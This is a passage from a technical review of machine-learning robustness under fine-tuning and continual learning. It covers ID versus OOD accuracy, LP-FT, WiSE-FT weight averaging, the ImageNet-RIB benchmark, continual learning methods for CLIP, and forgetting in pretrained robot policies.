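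### Whether ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy

Retention scores would be enough to measure robustness if a model's ID accuracy determined its OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plots ID accuracy against accuracy on a shifted test set for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. The plots use a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%.

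For many shifts the points lay almost on a straight line. The line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a later reproduction of it, and 98.4% among 162 satellite-image models tested on later years and scored on the region where they did worst. Accuracy still fell under shift, but by a predictable amount. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

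Such a line gives a baseline for judging robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which compares 204 models, defines effective robustness as accuracy beyond that baseline:

ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f)).

Acc_ref is accuracy on the reference dataset, such as ImageNet, and β gives the accuracy that standard models with the same Acc_ref reach on the shifted dataset. The same paper defines relative robustness as the change in accuracy on the shifted dataset that an intervention causes.

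Fine-tuning can lower a model's effective robustness without lowering its accuracy on shifted images. Suppose standard models that score 75% on ImageNet score 60% on shifted images, and those that score 85% on ImageNet score 72%. A pretrained model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 72% on shifted images has an effective robustness of 12 points. If fine-tuning raises its ImageNet accuracy to 85% and leaves its accuracy on shifted images at 72%, its effective robustness falls to zero.

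Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found that models pretrained on larger datasets had effective robustness during fine-tuning but lost it by the end. This result alone does not show that the models forgot anything.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, models classify tissue images by whether they contain a tumour, and the OOD test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

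Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked at Camelyon17 more closely. They took ten networks that differed only in random seed, froze the features and retrained the final layer for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. They then trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed each to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a wider range of accuracies and showed the inverse relation more clearly.

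Experiments on five more datasets found inverse correlations in four, including Waterbirds and a collection of research abstracts from different periods. The OOD score for Waterbirds was worst-group accuracy. Because all the groups appear in the training data, the Waterbirds result is weaker evidence about unseen distributions.

Teney and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier studies to the choice of models. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, the inverse pattern disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. Many studies also discard any model whose ID accuracy is below the maximum, which removes the models that could reveal a trade-off. Teney and colleagues trace the inverse pattern to spurious features, which lower the ID error but can raise the OOD error, as in the earlier regression problem. They do not estimate how often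 this happens in practice.

A retention score is an unreliable guide to robustness. Two updated models that both keep 95% ID accuracy on Camelyon17 have the same retention score, yet their OOD accuracies may differ by 45 points. If ID and OOD accuracy are inversely correlated, the checkpoint with the best retention can be less robust than others. Even a strong positive correlation may not hold for updated models, because Miller and colleagues' linear fits mostly describe models trained only on the reference data, and later training on other data can move a model off the line.

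### How fine-tuning can distort good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Ananya Kumar et al., 2022) compares two ways to adapt a pretrained model. Linear probing freezes the features and trains only a new final layer, the head. Full fine-tuning trains the head and the features together. The paper uses a two-layer linear network to explain why full fine-tuning can do worse than linear probing on OOD data even when it fits the ID data perfectly.

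A small version has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one feature:

prediction = v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂).

Here b₁ and b₂ define the feature and v is the head. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pretraining has produced b₁ = b₂ = 1. The feature is perfect because a head of v = 2 gives the correct output for every input. In the fine-tuning data, however, x₂ is always 0.

Linear probing changes only v. The value that fits the training data is v = 2, so the model is also right when x₂ is not 0. Full fine-tuning from a head of v = 0 goes differently:

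1. The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is 0 throughout training, so b₂ stays at 1.
2. Larger values of v and b₁ both reduce the training error, so both grow. With very small steps, v² and b₁² increase by the same amount.
3. The training error reaches zero when v × b₁ = 2, which happens at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60.
4. The model now predicts 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. It is exact on the training distribution, but for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it predicts 1.25 instead of 2.

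The head has adapted to the enlarged b₁ and is too small for the unchanged b₂. Early stopping would not help, because v rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2.

Ananya Kumar and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the OOD error of fine-tuning linear networks when the OOD data include directions missing from the training data. The bound holds throughout training and rises with the error in the initial head. As the pretrained features approach perfection, the OOD error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning has the lower ID error because it can correct them. The trade-off therefore depends on good features and a large shift.

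The analysis also suggests a remedy called LP-FT, which runs linear probing and then fine-tunes the whole network, starting from the resulting head. In the example, fine-tuning would start at v = 2 with no training error, so it would change nothing. The proof for LP-FT covers only perfect features, but the method also worked well in experiments with real networks. The table gives average percentage accuracy over six ID and ten OOD test sets, and lists the results for DomainNet, one of the datasets, separately.

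| Method | Average ID | Average OOD | DomainNet ID | DomainNet OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 84.5 | 55.5 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 | 89.4 | 79.7 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 | 91.6 | 80.7 |

Linear probing had higher OOD accuracy than full fine-tuning in eight of the ten tests. The exceptions were ImageNet-V2 and a reproduction of CIFAR-10, where the shift is small. The gap was by far the largest on DomainNet, which contains the same kinds of object in several styles. The models were trained on its sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. But full fine-tuning also did worse than linear probing on DomainNet's ID test, possibly because the training set had only about 20,000 images. Without DomainNet, linear probing's average OOD advantage falls from 6.9 to 5.0 points.

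Further tests partly support the proposed mechanism. Choosing the stopping point and learning rate by OOD accuracy raised fine-tuning's average to only 61.3%, below the 67.1% that linear probing reached with the same selection method. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. ID features moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small, whereas in the linear model the features of perpendicular inputs do not move at all. LP-FT moved both by about 0.001, which fits the idea that a good initial head protects the features.

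Losses of this kind also occur outside classification. In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023), researchers took a model that reconstructs medical scans and fine-tuned it on one new distribution at a time. The model improved on that distribution but became worse on all the other datasets.

### Averaging the old and new weights

CLIP is a family of OpenAI models trained to match images with captions from the web. A CLIP model can classify an image without task-specific training by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". Training on many tasks in sequence can erode this zero-shot ability, and even a single round of fine-tuning is enough to reduce the model's robustness.

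Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, propose WiSE-FT, which fine-tunes the model as usual and then averages its weights with the original ones:

θ = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new.

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The averaged model is a single network, so it needs no extra computation at inference. The table gives results for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, with the shifted accuracy averaged over the five variants described above.

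| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Only the final layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| WiSE-FT, all layers, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 4.8 points under distribution shift. Accuracy rose from 70.5% to 76.8% on ImageNet-V2, the variant closest to ImageNet, but fell from 77.7% to 65.4% on ImageNet-A. The average of the pretrained and fine-tuned models was more accurate than either model, both on ImageNet and on average under shift. In this case, improving on the new task did not require losing robustness.

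When fine-tuning changes only the final layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. Averaging helps because each model tends to be more confident where it is more accurate. Wortsman and colleagues measured this difference in confidence. As a hypothetical example, suppose positive scores favour the correct class. On an ordinary photograph, the fine-tuned model gives +4 and the zero-shot model gives −1. On a sketch, the fine-tuned model gives −1 and the zero-shot model gives +3. The averages are +1.5 and +1, so the combined model is right on both images.

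This identity does not hold when fine-tuning changes every layer. Averaging two networks trained from different random starting points usually gives accuracy no better than chance. Here the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stayed high along the straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues report this as an observation and leave the explanation open.

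"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" compared WiSE-FT with a penalty on the squared distance from the original weights, which resembles EWC with equal importance for every weight. Neither this penalty nor changes to the learning rate or training time gave a better combination of ImageNet and shifted accuracy than varying α, the fine-tuned model's share in WiSE-FT's weight average. The only other method to match this trade-off also averaged weights, using those from successive steps of fine-tuning. The paper cites Andreassen and colleagues, who had found that many continual learning methods did not provide robustness to several natural shifts.

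In the learning-rate experiments, two learning rates gave accuracies only 0.3 points apart on ImageNet, the reference data, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. ImageNet accuracy would therefore have given an engineer almost no basis for choosing between them.

WiSE-FT also helped on six other shifts, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. With α = 0.5, accuracy on the shifted data was between 1.7 and 23.2 percentage points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on the reference data fell by at most 0.3 points. An α of 0.5 was close to the best value in most of these tests, but it may not be for other models or training settings.

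*Model soups* (2022) averages the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same CLIP model with different settings. These averages gave better combinations of in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift than applying WiSE-FT to any single fine-tuned model. Mixing them with the original CLIP weights further improved accuracy under shift.

### A benchmark for inherited robustness

The experiments with CLIP used one fine-tuning dataset, ImageNet, for their main results. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) introduces ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark), which varies the fine-tuning dataset. It uses the five ImageNet variants above and three sets of altered photographs: ImageNet-Cartoon, ImageNet-Drawing and ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as noise and blur.

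The procedure takes one pretrained model and fine-tunes it on one of the eight datasets. It measures the model's accuracy on the other seven before and after, then repeats this with each dataset in turn. For fine-tuning dataset i, the robustness improvement score is

RI_i = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} [A_i(j) − A_pre(j)],

where n = 8, A_pre(j) is the pretrained model's accuracy on dataset j, and A_i(j) is its accuracy there after fine-tuning on dataset i. The mean over all eight choices of i is the mean robustness improvement. This is relative robustness, so zero means that the model has kept its average shifted accuracy.

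Hwang and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning, continual learning methods and methods designed for robustness. They left out replay because the pretraining data are often unavailable. The main model was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-1K. The table also includes two measures from their appendices. The average change in accuracy on ImageNet-1K is a standard retention score, and accuracy on ImageNet-R after training on it shows how closely the model fitted new data.

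| Method | Mean robustness improvement (points) | Change on ImageNet-1K (points) | Training accuracy on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.3 | 0.6 | 98.4 |
| Linear probing | 0.7 | 1.8 | 60.4 |
| LP-FT | 2.3 | 2.0 | 98.5 |
| EWC | 2.8 | −0.7 | 65.3 |
| LwF | 3.1 | 3.2 | 97.3 |
| WiSE-FT, equal weights | 3.6 | 2.7 | 71.2 |
| Average of four models | 3.9 | 2.6 | 75.5 |

The model in the last row averages the weights of the pretrained model and the models from plain fine-tuning, EWC and LwF. Hwang and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with three random seeds and found standard errors of at most 0.2 points, so the differences between methods are stable.

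Even plain fine-tuning improved robustness slightly, because the variants resemble one another in some respects. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-C raised accuracy on the other seven variants by 5.9 points, but fine-tuning on ImageNet-A lowered it by 4.0.

EWC and LwF, both designed to limit forgetting, more than doubled the average gain in robustness. This supports the idea that limiting forgetting can also protect robustness. But the methods ranked differently on retention and robustness. EWC had the worst retention score in the table, below that of plain fine-tuning, but was clearly the more robust of the two.

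Averaging gave the greatest robustness, but the averaged models fitted ImageNet-R much less closely than the model from plain fine-tuning, as the last column shows. Neither score includes this loss of fit. LwF gained nearly as much robustness as averaging and lost little of the fit. The last column reports accuracy on the training images, so it may exaggerate the difference in useful performance on new renditions.

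The benchmark's datasets also overlap. ImageNet-Cartoon, ImageNet-Drawing and ImageNet-C are all altered copies of ImageNet's validation images, so a model fine-tuned on one of them is then tested on other versions of the same images. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch share some images too. The overlap probably inflates both the robustness and the retention scores, though it affects every method.

### Larger losses after larger pretraining

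The results changed sharply for models pretrained on the most data. Hwang and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 CLIP models pretrained on either OpenAI's 400 million image-caption pairs or LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion pairs. Before the tests, these models and the one pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a labelled dataset of 14 million images, had also been trained on ImageNet-1K. The starting averages below come from the accuracies they report for each dataset, and the changes are mean robustness improvements.

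| Pretraining data | Average shifted accuracy at the start (%) | Change, plain fine-tuning | Change, EWC | Change, average of four models | Change, linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 42.7 | +1.3 | +2.8 | +3.9 | +0.7 |
| ImageNet-21K | 57.8 | −5.5 | +0.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |
| OpenAI's dataset | 60.6 | −38.0 | −12.7 | −16.0 | −2.0 |
| LAION-2B | 61.5 | −38.1 | −12.5 | −17.9 | −2.0 |

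After plain fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model, which had started with the highest accuracy, averaged about 23% on shifted data, compared with 44% for the ImageNet-1K model. The CLIP models started with more accuracy to lose, but that cannot fully explain their drop, because the ImageNet-21K model started almost as high and lost only 5.5 points.

EWC and averaging reduced the losses but did not prevent them. LwF hardly helped, and the LAION-2B model still lost 33.9 points with it. Linear probing kept nearly all the robustness because it left the features unchanged, but it fit the new data less well.

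Retention scores again understated the damage, as the LAION-2B model lost only about half as many points on ImageNet-1K as on shifted data. It lost 6.7 and 12.5 points respectively with EWC, and 9.6 and 21.6 with WiSE-FT at equal weights.

To examine the effect of scale, Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP models that had not trained on ImageNet. For the ViT-B/32 design, the average loss rose from 7.3 points after pretraining on 100 million images to 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after two billion. Researchers have reported a similar difficulty with language models pretrained on very large amounts of text. The loss also varied with design. After pretraining on LAION-2B, a ConvNeXt network lost 16.9 points, compared with 37.4 for ViT-B/16.

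The size of the fine-tuning dataset also mattered. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on a few ImageNet training images per class, its accuracy collapsed on both ImageNet and the shifted variants. With more images, accuracy on the variants recovered. The supervised models, pretrained on labelled ImageNet data, did not show this pattern.

Missing classes might also explain part of the loss, but they cannot be the main cause. ImageNet-R has only 200 of ImageNet-Sketch's 1,000 classes, so a model fine-tuned on ImageNet-R may stop predicting the other 800. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adjusting a classifier's outputs recovered much of the accuracy lost on absent classes. However, the collapse also occurred when they fine-tuned on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which cover every class. The LAION-2B model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch then fell from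 55.4% to 23.4%, while the ImageNet-1K model's rose from 28.0% to 29.5%.

The training settings had the largest effect. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, a common choice for supervised image classifiers. An appendix reports the same test with AdamW, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, and a learning rate of 0.00001, which is typical for CLIP. With these settings, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1 and still fitted the fine-tuning data almost perfectly.

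The CLIP-based models still lost more accuracy than the supervised ones, but the ordering of the final accuracies changed. Subtracting the LAION-2B model's 4.8-point loss from its starting average gives a final accuracy of about 57%, compared with roughly 44% for the ImageNet-1K model. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the headline result, namely that robustness from large-scale pretraining is easier to lose and that a poor choice of settings can destroy it.

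The mixing weight in WiSE-FT, α, was similarly important. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1, so that the original model supplied 90% of each weight, cut the LAION-2B model's loss from 21.6 to 2.4 points. However, Hwang and colleagues found this value by searching on the test results. A model that takes so little from the fine-tuned weights also may not learn much of the new task.

The reason large-scale pretraining has this effect remains unclear. The CLIP-based models learned the new data more slowly than the ImageNet-21K model, so rapid overfitting does not explain the effect. Internal features changed most at one layer in the sixth block of the network, but freezing that layer increased the loss from 38.1 to 50.1 points.

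### When full fine-tuning is more robust

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, reached a seemingly opposite result. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on one of DomainNet's six domains and tested it on the domains it had not seen. They compared seven methods, including several that train only a small number of weights. Average OOD accuracy was highest for full fine-tuning (73%) and lowest for linear probing (61%). OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy, then levelled off, and declined slightly after training had converged.

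Fine-tuning did produce a trade-off between accuracy and robustness to adversarial changes. On a dataset of everyday objects, accuracy on adversarially altered images peaked at about 25% early in fine-tuning and then fell to about 10%, while accuracy on unaltered images reached about 90%.

The table sets the comparisons between full fine-tuning and linear probing side by side.

| Study | Pretrained model | Fine-tuning data | Measure | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
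|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ananya Kumar and colleagues | ResNet-50 | DomainNet sketches | Accuracy on three other domains | 55.5% | 79.7% |
| Li and colleagues | ViT-Base, ImageNet-21K | One DomainNet domain | Highest accuracy reached on unseen domains | 73% | 61% |
| Hwang and colleagues | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1K | One ImageNet variant | Change on the other seven | +1.3 points | +0.7 points |
| Hwang and colleagues | ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | One ImageNet variant | Change on the other seven | −38.1 points | −2.0 points |

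Li and colleagues' results differ from Hwang and colleagues' results for CLIP largely because the two studies measured different things. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues' model had no classifier for DomainNet's classes, so it had no earlier accuracy to lose. Its score of 73% shows that it applied what it had learned from one domain to others. The experiment did not test other tasks, so it doesn't show how much the model forgot on them. Li and colleagues also used a supervised ImageNet-21K model rather than CLIP, and Hwang and colleagues found only modest losses in models of that type.

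Differences in measurement explain less of the disagreement with Ananya Kumar and colleagues, who also reported accuracy on unseen DomainNet domains. Li and colleagues recorded the highest OOD accuracy at any checkpoint, which hides later declines and can only be found with OOD data. But when Kumar and colleagues chose checkpoints by OOD accuracy, full fine-tuning gained only 2 points on average, much less than the 24-point gap on DomainNet.

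The training data and the pretrained features are more likely causes. Ananya Kumar and colleagues used a reduced version of DomainNet with about 20,000 training images, on which full fine-tuning did poorly even in the ID test. The complete dataset has almost 590,000 images, which gives full fine-tuning more examples to learn transferable features from. The theory of feature distortion also predicts an advantage for linear probing only when the frozen features already suit both the training and the test distribution. ImageNet-21K consists mainly of photographs, so its features may suit sketches and quick drawings less well. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unknown how much of the difference each explains.

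## Learning many tasks in sequence: image-text models and robot policies

Fine-tuning a pretrained model even once can lower its robustness, and a continual learner is fine-tuned many times. Studies of image-text models such as CLIP measure how well a model retains the tasks it has learned and how well it still handles tasks it has not yet trained on. Studies of robot policies found almost no forgetting of learned tasks, but one of them did find forgetting when it repeated the tests with different cameras, lighting and object layouts.

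### Scoring tasks before the model learns them

CLIP's accuracy on a dataset it has not yet trained on can fall when it trains on others, a loss that researchers call zero-shot degradation. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*, introduced a benchmark for it called Multi-domain Task Incremental Learning (MTIL). CLIP trains on 11 datasets in turn, including aircraft models, textures, satellite images, flowers and handwritten digits. After each one, the researchers test it on all 11. Three scores summarise the resulting matrix of checkpoints and tasks:

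- Transfer is the accuracy on each dataset at the checkpoints before the model trains on it, averaged over those checkpoints and then over datasets. The first dataset does not count, because no checkpoint comes before it.
- Average is the mean accuracy over all datasets and all checkpoints.
- Last is the mean accuracy over all datasets after the final task.

For the invented matrix of tasks A, B and C given earlier, Transfer is 0.35, Average is 0.67 and Last is 0.77. Transfer uses only the cells above the diagonal.

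A Transfer score is hard to interpret without the original model's accuracy. Before training on any of these tasks, CLIP averages 69.4% on the ten datasets that count towards Transfer and 65.3% on all 11. With plain sequential fine-tuning, Transfer is 44.6% and Last is 77.3%. Training therefore raised average accuracy on all 11 tasks by 12 points, but lowered it by almost 25 points on tasks the model had not yet been trained on.

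Replay does not easily prevent this loss, because CLIP's pretraining data are private and images from the new tasks are a poor substitute. Zheng and colleagues report that replaying those images improves accuracy on the learned tasks but lowers zero-shot accuracy. Published scores fit this pattern. *Stabilizing the Modality Gap* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists a Transfer of 56.9% for LwF, which stores no images, and 50.4% for iCaRL, which does. *DIMoE-Adapters* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a Last of 74.6% for LwF and 80.1% for iCaRL. The two methods also differ in other ways, so storing images may not explain the whole difference.

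### The original model as a teacher

Zheng and colleagues' own method, ZSCL, uses the original CLIP model as a teacher throughout, comparing the current model with it on a separate reference set of 100,000 ImageNet photographs. LwF instead takes its target outputs from the model as it stood just before the current task, so any damage from previous tasks becomes part of the target.

For each reference image, CLIP computes a similarity score sⱼ with each of m texts and converts the scores to probabilities:

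pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).

ZSCL penalises differences between the current model's probabilities and the original model's. It does the same in the other direction, comparing each text with a batch of images. The total loss is

L = L_task + λ(L_image + L_text),

where L_task is the ordinary classification loss on the new dataset and λ sets the weight of the two comparisons. The reference images need no labels, and the texts need not describe them, because the aim is only to keep the relative similarities unchanged.

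In Zheng and colleagues' tests of this loss, Transfer rose from 44.6% to 56.8% when the texts were ImageNet class names. It reached 58.9% with 13,000 web captions and 58.7% with 1,000 random sentences, so the text hardly needed to be meaningful. The choice of images mattered somewhat more. Replacing ImageNet images with flower photographs gave a Transfer of 54.7% and lowered Last from 83.0% to 80.8%.

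ZSCL also averages the model's weights, but unlike WiSE-FT it keeps a running average of versions saved at regular intervals during training. The complete method scored 68.1% on Transfer, 1.3 points below the original CLIP, and 83.6% on Last.

A separate copy of CLIP fine-tuned for each dataset averages 89.2%, about 6 points more than ZSCL's single model. The gap is largest on aircraft, the first dataset in the sequence, where ZSCL finishes at 40.6% and a separate model reaches 62.0%. ZSCL also needs a lot of compute and storage. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (Jo and Kim, 2025) reports that it takes 47 GPU-hours and 10.5 GB of extra storage for the reference data and the second model.

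### Updates in directions that old tasks do not use

Newer methods try to reduce this cost by restricting how the weights can change. Suppose one output of a layer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and x₂ is 0 for every image from the old tasks. Training can then change the weight on x₂ without affecting any of those images. If the weight rises to 3, an old image with inputs (1, 0) still produces 2. In general, if the rows of a matrix X hold a layer's inputs on old data, an update ΔW leaves the layer's outputs on those data unchanged whenever

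X ΔW = 0.

The directions that satisfy this equation form the null space of X. Peng and colleagues' method, FPCD, confines updates to an approximation of this space, since real layers have few completely unused directions. It stores one summary matrix per layer, which stays the same size as tasks are added. Data from earlier tasks cover only part of what CLIP learned in pretraining, so FPCD also distils from the original model on a small reference set.

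The equation protects outputs only for inputs like those in X. In the example, an altered version of the old image might have inputs (1, 0.5), and the update would change its output from 3 to 3.5. Shifted images can have components along the directions that the method leaves free for new tasks, so the protection may be weakest for the inputs that matter most for robustness.

Jo and Kim's method, NuSA-CL, finds room in the weights themselves and stores no data at all. A singular value decomposition splits each weight matrix into directions ordered by strength. NuSA-CL trains a small matrix M that acts only within the weakest directions:

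ΔW = U M Vᵀ,

where U and V hold those directions and stay fixed during the task. After each task, it adds ΔW to the weights and repeats the decomposition, so the model never grows. Jo and Kim prove a bound on the overlap between the old weights and the update, but they note that this does not guarantee unchanged predictions.

The rank, or number of directions available for updates, controls the trade-off between old and new tasks. In one set of tests, raising the rank from 32 to 256 increased average forgetting from 1.5 to 5.1 points but improved accuracy on the current task. At rank 128, updates in the weakest directions caused 2.6 points of forgetting, compared with 4.4 for the strongest directions and 4.6 for random ones.

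Much of the benefit comes from making smaller changes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common technique that trains a small addition to each weight matrix. In Jo and Kim's comparison, it had a Transfer of 63.9% without any protection for old tasks, and NuSA-CL raised this to 68.6%.

### Separate modules for separate tasks

In DIMoE-Adapters, Qin and colleagues freeze CLIP's weights and add small trainable modules called experts. Each task gets its own router, which chooses the experts that process an image. The method freezes the router and its experts once the task ends. It adds an expert when a heavily used one is learning unstably and removes experts that contribute little. At test time, it compares an image's features with clusters recorded for each learned task. If the image closely matches a task's clusters, the method uses that task's router; otherwise, it uses the original CLIP.

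The table compares these methods on the 11 MTIL datasets, learned in the same order. MoE-Adapters is an earlier method with a fixed number of experts.

| Method | Transfer (%) | Average (%) | Last (%) | Trained parameters | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.4 | 65.3 | 65.3 | None | None |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 44.6 | 55.9 | 77.3 | 149.6 million | None |
| ZSCL | 68.1 | 75.4 | 83.6 | 149.6 million | 10.5 GB |
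| MoE-Adapters | 68.9 | 76.7 | 85.0 | 59.8 million | 4.8 GB |
| NuSA-CL | 68.6 | 75.1 | 82.8 | 1.5 million | None |
| DIMoE-Adapters | 69.3 | 79.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 million | Grows with the number of tasks |

NuSA-CL uses by far the least compute, at 1.2 GPU-hours, but finishes 6.4 points below the average of separately fine-tuned models. Forgetting of about 2.6 points would explain less than half of that gap, which suggests that restricting updates also keeps the model from fully learning some tasks. DIMoE-Adapters nearly closes the gap by adding parameters.

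With one shared router and no comparison against the recorded clusters, its Transfer score was 54.9%. Adding the comparison raised it to 69.1%, almost the same as the original CLIP. The system therefore preserves zero-shot accuracy mainly through OOD detection, by identifying unfamiliar images and sending them to an unchanged model. This works well when the unfamiliar images belong to a different task.

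MTIL does not test the harder case of an unfamiliar kind of image of a learned class. For example, the system could send a drawing of an aircraft to the original CLIP, which correctly identifies only 24.3% of aircraft photographs, or to experts trained only on photographs. In either case, the full system's 61.7% accuracy on aircraft photographs would not predict its accuracy on drawings.

### A separate part of the representation for each task

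*TASSO* (Sun, Barbato and colleagues, 2026) trains CLIP's whole image encoder, which represents an image as 512 numbers. For each task, it learns a 144-dimensional subspace of this representation and adds a classification loss that depends only on the image's position within that subspace. This is meant to let the model learn freely in the subspace while the rest of the representation stays stable. TASSO discards the subspaces after training, so the final model is no larger than the original.

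To keep the encoder stable, TASSO penalises the angle between its outputs and those of its version from before the current task, both inside and outside the subspace. It compares these outputs on 100,000 unlabelled ImageNet photographs.

Sun and colleagues tested TASSO on eight datasets in eight orders. They define zero-shot degradation as the original CLIP's accuracy on a dataset minus the model's lowest accuracy on it at any checkpoint before training on that dataset. In one order, for example, accuracy on a dataset of human actions started at 64.26% and fell as low as 63.60% before the model trained on it, a degradation of 0.66 points. The table gives averages over all eight orders.

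| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) | Zero-shot degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 75.2 | 12.0 | 21.2 |
| LwF | 78.8 | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| iCaRL | 78.6 | 8.0 | 12.9 |
| ZSCL | 82.9 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| MoE-Adapters | 82.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| TASSO | 85.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

iCaRL again forgot slightly less than LwF and lost more zero-shot accuracy. TASSO did best on all three measures, but the subspace was not what protected the old abilities. Without the comparison to the earlier encoder, adding the subspace loss increased zero-shot degradation from 11.6 to 17.6 points in one order. With the comparison in place, the subspace loss raised final accuracy from 85.1% to 85.7%.

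Replacing the angle with the ordinary squared distance as the measure of distance raised degradation in that order from 0.4 to 1.9 points. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of CLIP's representations, which lie on a sphere. Another possible reason is that the squared distance hardly penalises slight movements of the representation, because squaring makes small distances very small.

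The stability loss still hinders learning somewhat. Doubling its weight lowered final accuracy from 85.7% to 85.4% and forgetting from 0.8 to 0.7 points. Both differences are small given that the standard deviation across random seeds was about 0.2 points for each measure.

All these scores are averages over whole datasets, which can hide larger changes on unusual images. In *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation*, He, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much CLIP's predictions for images of old classes changed during later training. The change grew with an image's distance from the text describing its class, and ZSCL reduced this pattern but did not remove it.

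Part of the explanation is mathematical. If the model gives an old class probability P in a comparison with one new class, a small change Δm in the difference between their scores alters P by approximately

ΔP = P(1 − P) Δm / τ,

where τ is a constant. The same change in scores therefore moves an image at P = 0.5 about five times as far as an image at P = 0.95. He and colleagues studied borderline images, not images from a new distribution, but a shift that makes a familiar object harder to recognise could push more images towards that border.

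### Near-zero forgetting in robot policies

A robot policy uses camera images and other sensor readings to choose the robot's movements. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares large pretrained policies with small ones trained from scratch. One of the pretrained policies, Pi0, combines an image-text model with a module that generates movements. Its developers had already trained it on a large collection of robot demonstrations.

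The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each of its four suites has ten tasks:

- Spatial asks the robot to pick up the same bowl from different places.
- Object changes the item that it must put in a basket.
- Goal keeps the scene fixed and changes the action, such as opening a drawer or turning on a stove.
- LIBERO-10 varies the scene, the objects and the actions together.

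The policies learned each suite's tasks in order by imitating demonstrations, while replaying 1,000 stored samples from every earlier task, about 20% of that task's data. Liu and colleagues measured forgetting as negative backward transfer, the average drop in success rate between the end of a task's training and all later checkpoints. Averaged over the four suites, forgetting was −0.02 for Pi0 and 0.03 for GR00T N1.5, another pretrained policy. For three small policies, it was between 0.13 and 0.25.

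Without replay, pretraining did not prevent forgetting. On the Object suite, Pi0 lost 0.70 of its success rate with plain sequential training and 0.61 with EWC, but nothing with replay. With replay, it learned new tasks there almost as well as with sequential training, with success rates of 0.90 and 0.91 respectively. The gap was larger on LIBERO-10, at 0.59 with replay and 0.64 with sequential training.

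Forgetting also depended on the amount of replay. With 100 samples per task instead of 1,000, forgetting was about 0.1 to 0.2 for the pretrained policies and 0.4 to 0.5 for the small ones. With ten samples, every policy forgot most of what it had learned.

At 1,000 samples, low forgetting did not mean that a policy performed well. Pi0 trained from scratch had forgetting of −0.04 across three suites, about the same as the pretrained version's −0.03. But it had learned less, with an average success rate of 0.66 compared with 0.86 for the pretrained version.

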